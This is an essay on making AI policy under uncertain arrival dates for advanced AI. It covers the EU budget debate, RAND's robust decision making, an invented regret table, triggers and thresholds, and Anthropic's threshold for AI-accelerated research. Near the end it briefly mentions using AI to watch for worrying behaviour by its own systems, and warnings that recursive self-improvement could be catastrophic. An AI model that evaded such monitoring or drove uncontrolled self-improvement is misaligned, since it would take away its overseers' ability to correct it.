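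Responding to the scientists, a Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI within a year. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so plans shouldn't be tied to predictions five or ten years old. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" rather than trying to guess the future.

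This is a better argument than the one in the speech, but it doesn't quite match what von der Leyen said, because she gave a date. She could reply that AI might "approach" human reasoning without reaching it, but that claim is so vague that almost any year would fit. AI systems produced major mathematical results in 2026, so her date looks less foolish than her critics thought. Those results don't make her sources more reliable, because company chiefs would have had the same reasons to promise rapid progress even if it hadn't come.

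### Does the budget argument need the forecast?

The case for a flexible budget depends only on the claim that nobody can forecast AI well enough to fix seven years of spending in advance, so it holds even if the prediction for 2026 deserves no weight. The record since 2020 supports that claim, because Cotra's median and the Metaculus median have both moved at least a decade earlier. The proposed budget runs through 2034, by which time the forecasts available when von der Leyen presented it will be nine years old.

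A flexible budget would suit even people who think AI is a bubble. If the signatories are right, the EU will want to stop paying for AI projects when the bubble bursts, which is easier if it hasn't promised the money in advance.

However, von der Leyen's forecast about AI can't show how flexible the budget should be. On Liboreiro's figure for the current budget, the uncommitted share of less than 4 per cent comes to less than about €48 billion over seven years. Whether the next budget should leave twice or five times that share uncommitted depends on what the EU would give up. Farmers and regional governments need to know what they will receive before they plan a project, and uncommitted money gives more power to whoever later decides how to spend it.

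The critics have a stronger case against other parts of EU policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) points out that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Building a data centre is much harder to reverse than setting up a reserve fund. If officials justify that expansion by saying AGI is near, they need a forecast with a definition of AGI, probabilities, and sources that don't sell chips or models. They could justify some of it by ordinary demand for computing, without taking any view about AGI.

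### Official horizons in 2026

EU leaders have not yet made a decision based on von der Leyen's inference. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on the budget in November 2026. They will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026).

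The budget would run to 2034, Britain's AI strategy runs to 2031 and its scenarios stop at 2030. In these arguments, officials have mostly mentioned forecasts of 2040 or later to set them aside. The White House discounted a survey that pointed to 2040, and von der Leyen mentioned 2050 to show how wrong an old expectation had been. She gave no source for that date either, and her speech doesn't show that anyone had used it to set spending.

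Negele and colleagues think von der Leyen should commission a full report on preparing Europe for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. They estimate that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. The next EU budget would cover only the first half of that period, so it has to allow for AGI arriving either during the budget period or afterwards.

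## Rules that do not depend on one date

A seven-year budget has to work whether AGI arrives in its second year or long after it ends. Water agencies have faced similar problems with droughts, and insurers with terrorist attacks, and some of their methods are useful for AI.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for cases of deep uncertainty, in which the people making a decision can't agree on how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails:

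1. Officials and the people affected agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they can't predict.
2. Analysts use a computer model to try each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They work out what the failures have in common.
4. They compare ways to fix the weakness, amend the policy and test it again.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California drew up a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were that high only when rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future. The agency could reduce this risk without knowing how likely it was. Keeping the same early investments but checking every five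 years for a growing gap between supply and demand cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change accepted the result, so people with very different AI timelines might also be able to agree on a policy.

The method still requires some judgement about probability. Counting failures treats each of the 200 futures as equally important, and someone has to choose which futures to include. AI is also harder to model than water, because engineers know roughly how rainfall affects a reservoir, but nobody has a tested model of how a licensing law would affect the risk of losing control of AI. The method is therefore better for finding weaknesses in AI policies than for scoring them.

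### Three policies and three arrival dates

A small invented example shows how the choice of policy can depend on the way a government handles uncertainty. The government can wait, build capacity by hiring experts and learning to test models, or restrict the training of the largest models now. AI that can do all human work may arrive early (by 2032), in the middle (2033 to 2045) or late (after 2045 or never). The table gives the loss to society in each case, so lower numbers are better:

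| Policy | Early (20% chance) | Middle (30%) | Late (50%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 70 | 10 | 5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 20 | 35 | 27.5 | 35 |

The expected loss weights each loss by its probability. For building capacity it is

0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 19.5

which is the lowest of the three, so building capacity has the highest expected value. *Regret* is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the date on which AI actually arrives. If AI arrives early, a government that only built capacity loses 70 when it could have lost 20, a regret of 50. Restricting now has the smallest worst-case regret, 35, which occurs if AI arrives late and the country has given up years of benefits for nothing.

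Minimising the largest regret appeals to people who distrust forecasts because it doesn't use probabilities, but it would therefore still recommend restriction if early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the recommendation. Suppose a minister proposes racing ahead with huge subsidies, with a loss of 200 if AI arrives early, a loss of 60 if it arrives in the middle, and a gain of 20 if it arrives late. The policy is terrible by either measure. But because of the possible gain, the largest regret from restricting now rises to 55, while the largest regret from building capacity stays at 50, so building capacity becomes the recommended choice.

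Under the expected-value rule, the best choice does depend on the forecast. If the chance of middle arrival is held at 30 per cent, restricting now is better than building capacity when the chance of early arrival is above 30 per cent. *AI 2027* would put the chance of early arrival well above that, and the LEAP experts would put it well below. Waiting is better than building capacity only if the chance of late arrival is above about 86 per cent, and it is lower than that in both forecasts.

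In this example, building capacity does badly only if AI arrives early. The government could also pass a standby law that lets officials restrict training if they see an agreed warning sign. Suppose the law adds 3 to the loss whatever happens, and that the total loss from early arrival falls to 30 if the warning comes in time. The expected loss is then 13.9 and the largest regret is 10, so the combined policy is the best by both measures. If the warning never works, the expected loss is 22.5, which is higher than without the law. Leaving aside false alarms, the law is worth having if the warning has at least a 35 per cent chance of working.

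### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort real policies by how much they depend on AI timelines. They think some are worth adopting whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through methods not yet invented. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only under certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it is not.

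Their advice to base security measures on what AI can do, and labour policy on its observed effects, has two qualifications. Security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, and governments have to prepare labour policy in advance because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up. Their call to support AI research regardless of timelines has the same weakness as the White House's in 2016, because the right split between capability and safety research depends on the timeline.

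Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking plans that assume a distant date: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Before using these triggers, an official would need to know how often AI must succeed at the projects and whether "half of AI research" means half the tasks, half the working hours or half the useful ideas.

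Reaching either trigger would start a review, not bring a new rule into force. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" with automatic consequences, because it is hard to predict which abilities will matter or what the right response will be. A review makes a mistaken response less likely, but it also gives officials who would rather not act an easy way to delay.

Sarma and colleagues also call for forecasts conditional on policy choices. The invented table should include such forecasts, because it uses the same probabilities for every policy, even though a restriction that worked would make early arrival less likely.

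Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This matters little for its recommendations, which people can judge on their merits. But the report makes a mistake about full automation of labour, so readers should check its factual claims against their sources.

### Four ways to make a rule adaptable

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to do something if a stated event happens. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, made one about his own views. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he recalls opposing California's Senate Bill 1047 because AI models were still poor at reflecting on a problem and catching their own mistakes. He publicly promised to change his mind if that improved. OpenAI then released o1, a model that works through problems before answering, and after a few weeks Ball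 concluded that this was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported SB 53, the bill's narrower successor. The commitment worked because he had named the evidence in advance, though it bound only him.

A *compute threshold*, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing power. A company can work out before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, which it can't do if the threshold is based on the finished model's abilities. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Ball thinks SB 1047's threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. Models such as o1 gain some of their ability from computing power they use while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

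A *review date* obliges officials to look at a policy again even if nothing dramatic has happened. The Californian water agency, for example, held a check every five years, and made it meaningful by setting in advance how large a gap would call for action. For AI, five years between reviews would be far too long.

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the federal government would share the largest losses. By 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. Its budget office and the Treasury expected renewal to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without the law Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the law would save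 money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the law. The deadline led people to test an assumption they might otherwise have left alone.

Okafor and Lindqvist, the two invented committee members, could use these tools without agreeing on when AI will arrive. They could hire testers now, let the agency license only training runs above a threshold, review the threshold every six months and have the licensing power expire in 2032. Okafor would get an early start, and Lindqvist would keep the option value of waiting.

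### How triggers fail

A trigger is useless if the warning comes too late. Suppose a government wants restrictions in force before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a year, or 2,000 hours, and needs 18 months to introduce them. If D is the dangerous task length, L is the lead time and d is the time in which task length doubles, the trigger has to be no higher than

D / 2^(L/d)

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows 32-fold in 18 months, so the trigger should be set at about 63 hours. RAND's trigger, software projects lasting several weeks (at least 80 hours of work), would come too late for this government. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, the trigger would have to be set at 11 hours, which public models have already passed. Choosing a trigger therefore requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve after reaching it.

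Companies can also game the measure. They can train a model with slightly less computing power to stay under a compute threshold, and they can often arrange a high or low test score. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of their release, so a law that named a benchmark might soon need a new benchmark.

Even honest people can disagree about whether AI has reached a threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If a law applied once the pace of progress had doubled, the choice of method could decide whether it applied. The law would have to specify the method, or at least who chooses it.

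Finally, someone needs the authority to act. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones, but no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. An official who sees the warning can't do much if the legislature hasn't granted the necessary powers, and a company may be unwilling to act without its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company won't unilaterally slow the frontier of AI development. It does accept smaller delays, and postponed training a new model to improve its protection against model theft first, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

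These weaknesses compound, because a standby law works only if a timely warning comes, people accept the measurement, and somebody then acts. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the law has a 34 per cent chance of working, just below the 35 per cent it needed in the earlier example.

### A trigger based on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company reaches it if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

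On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for prospective investors, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner), not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

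Anthropic had a good reason to count expected progress. Much of its evidence lags behind its research, such as test results for models that its researchers finished developing some time earlier. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. A company that waits for proof may not apply its safeguards until after it has done the research.

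The disadvantage is that outsiders find it much harder to check an expectation than a measurement. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version. METR, which could read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

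The public can't examine the November decision even that closely. Anthropic stopped METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The company hasn't said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Readers can't judge from Anthropic's incentives whether the forecast is right, because meeting the threshold commits the company to more safety work but also shows investors that its research is speeding up.

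The policy's response is mainly closer monitoring and more research. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by its staff and its own systems, and do more work on security and alignment. It makes stronger recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A regulator could keep the benefit of early warnings from forecasts while making the forecasts easier to check. When a company bases a decision on a forecast, the regulator could require it to file that forecast, with dates and probabilities, and let an outside evaluator score it later. The regulator could also add a measured threshold, so that a company whose forecast was too cautious would still have to act once measurements reached the threshold.

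### Firm limits or no new powers

Some people think there is no longer time for adaptive rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He thinks the likely result would be catastrophic and that people could still stop the laboratories. If he is right about the date, a government that needs 18 months to respond to a warning could no longer respond in time. A ban also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that its AI is safe, whereas under a trigger the regulator has to show that AI has become dangerous before it can act.

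Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong, or that progress could hit a bottleneck. In that case, a firm limit would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. A limit also would not end arguments about thresholds, because somebody would still have to decide when to lift it. Even the gradually rising ceiling in *AI 2040: Plan A* would need a new agreement at each step.

Ball objects to adaptive rules for nearly the opposite reason. He guesses that transformative AI will arrive between 2029 and 2035, but he wants much more confidence in a prediction before using it to write laws that could affect millions of people. Regulation tends to lock in its writers' assumptions. A standby power has the same problem, because today's legislators have to guess which warning sign will matter. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball worried that early attempts to control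 AI could cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. He prefers "no regrets" measures that are useful whatever happens, much like those Sarma and colleagues recommend for any date.

One of Ball's readers replied that waiting can also lock a country in. Ball expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so by the time legislators know what a good law would look like, they may be unable to pass it. His change of mind about California's bills also shows how long a careful response can take. He waited for the evidence, recognised it within weeks and supported a new bill a year later. That was soon enough because o1 didn't cause a catastrophe in the meantime. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so another year's delay could be much more dangerous.
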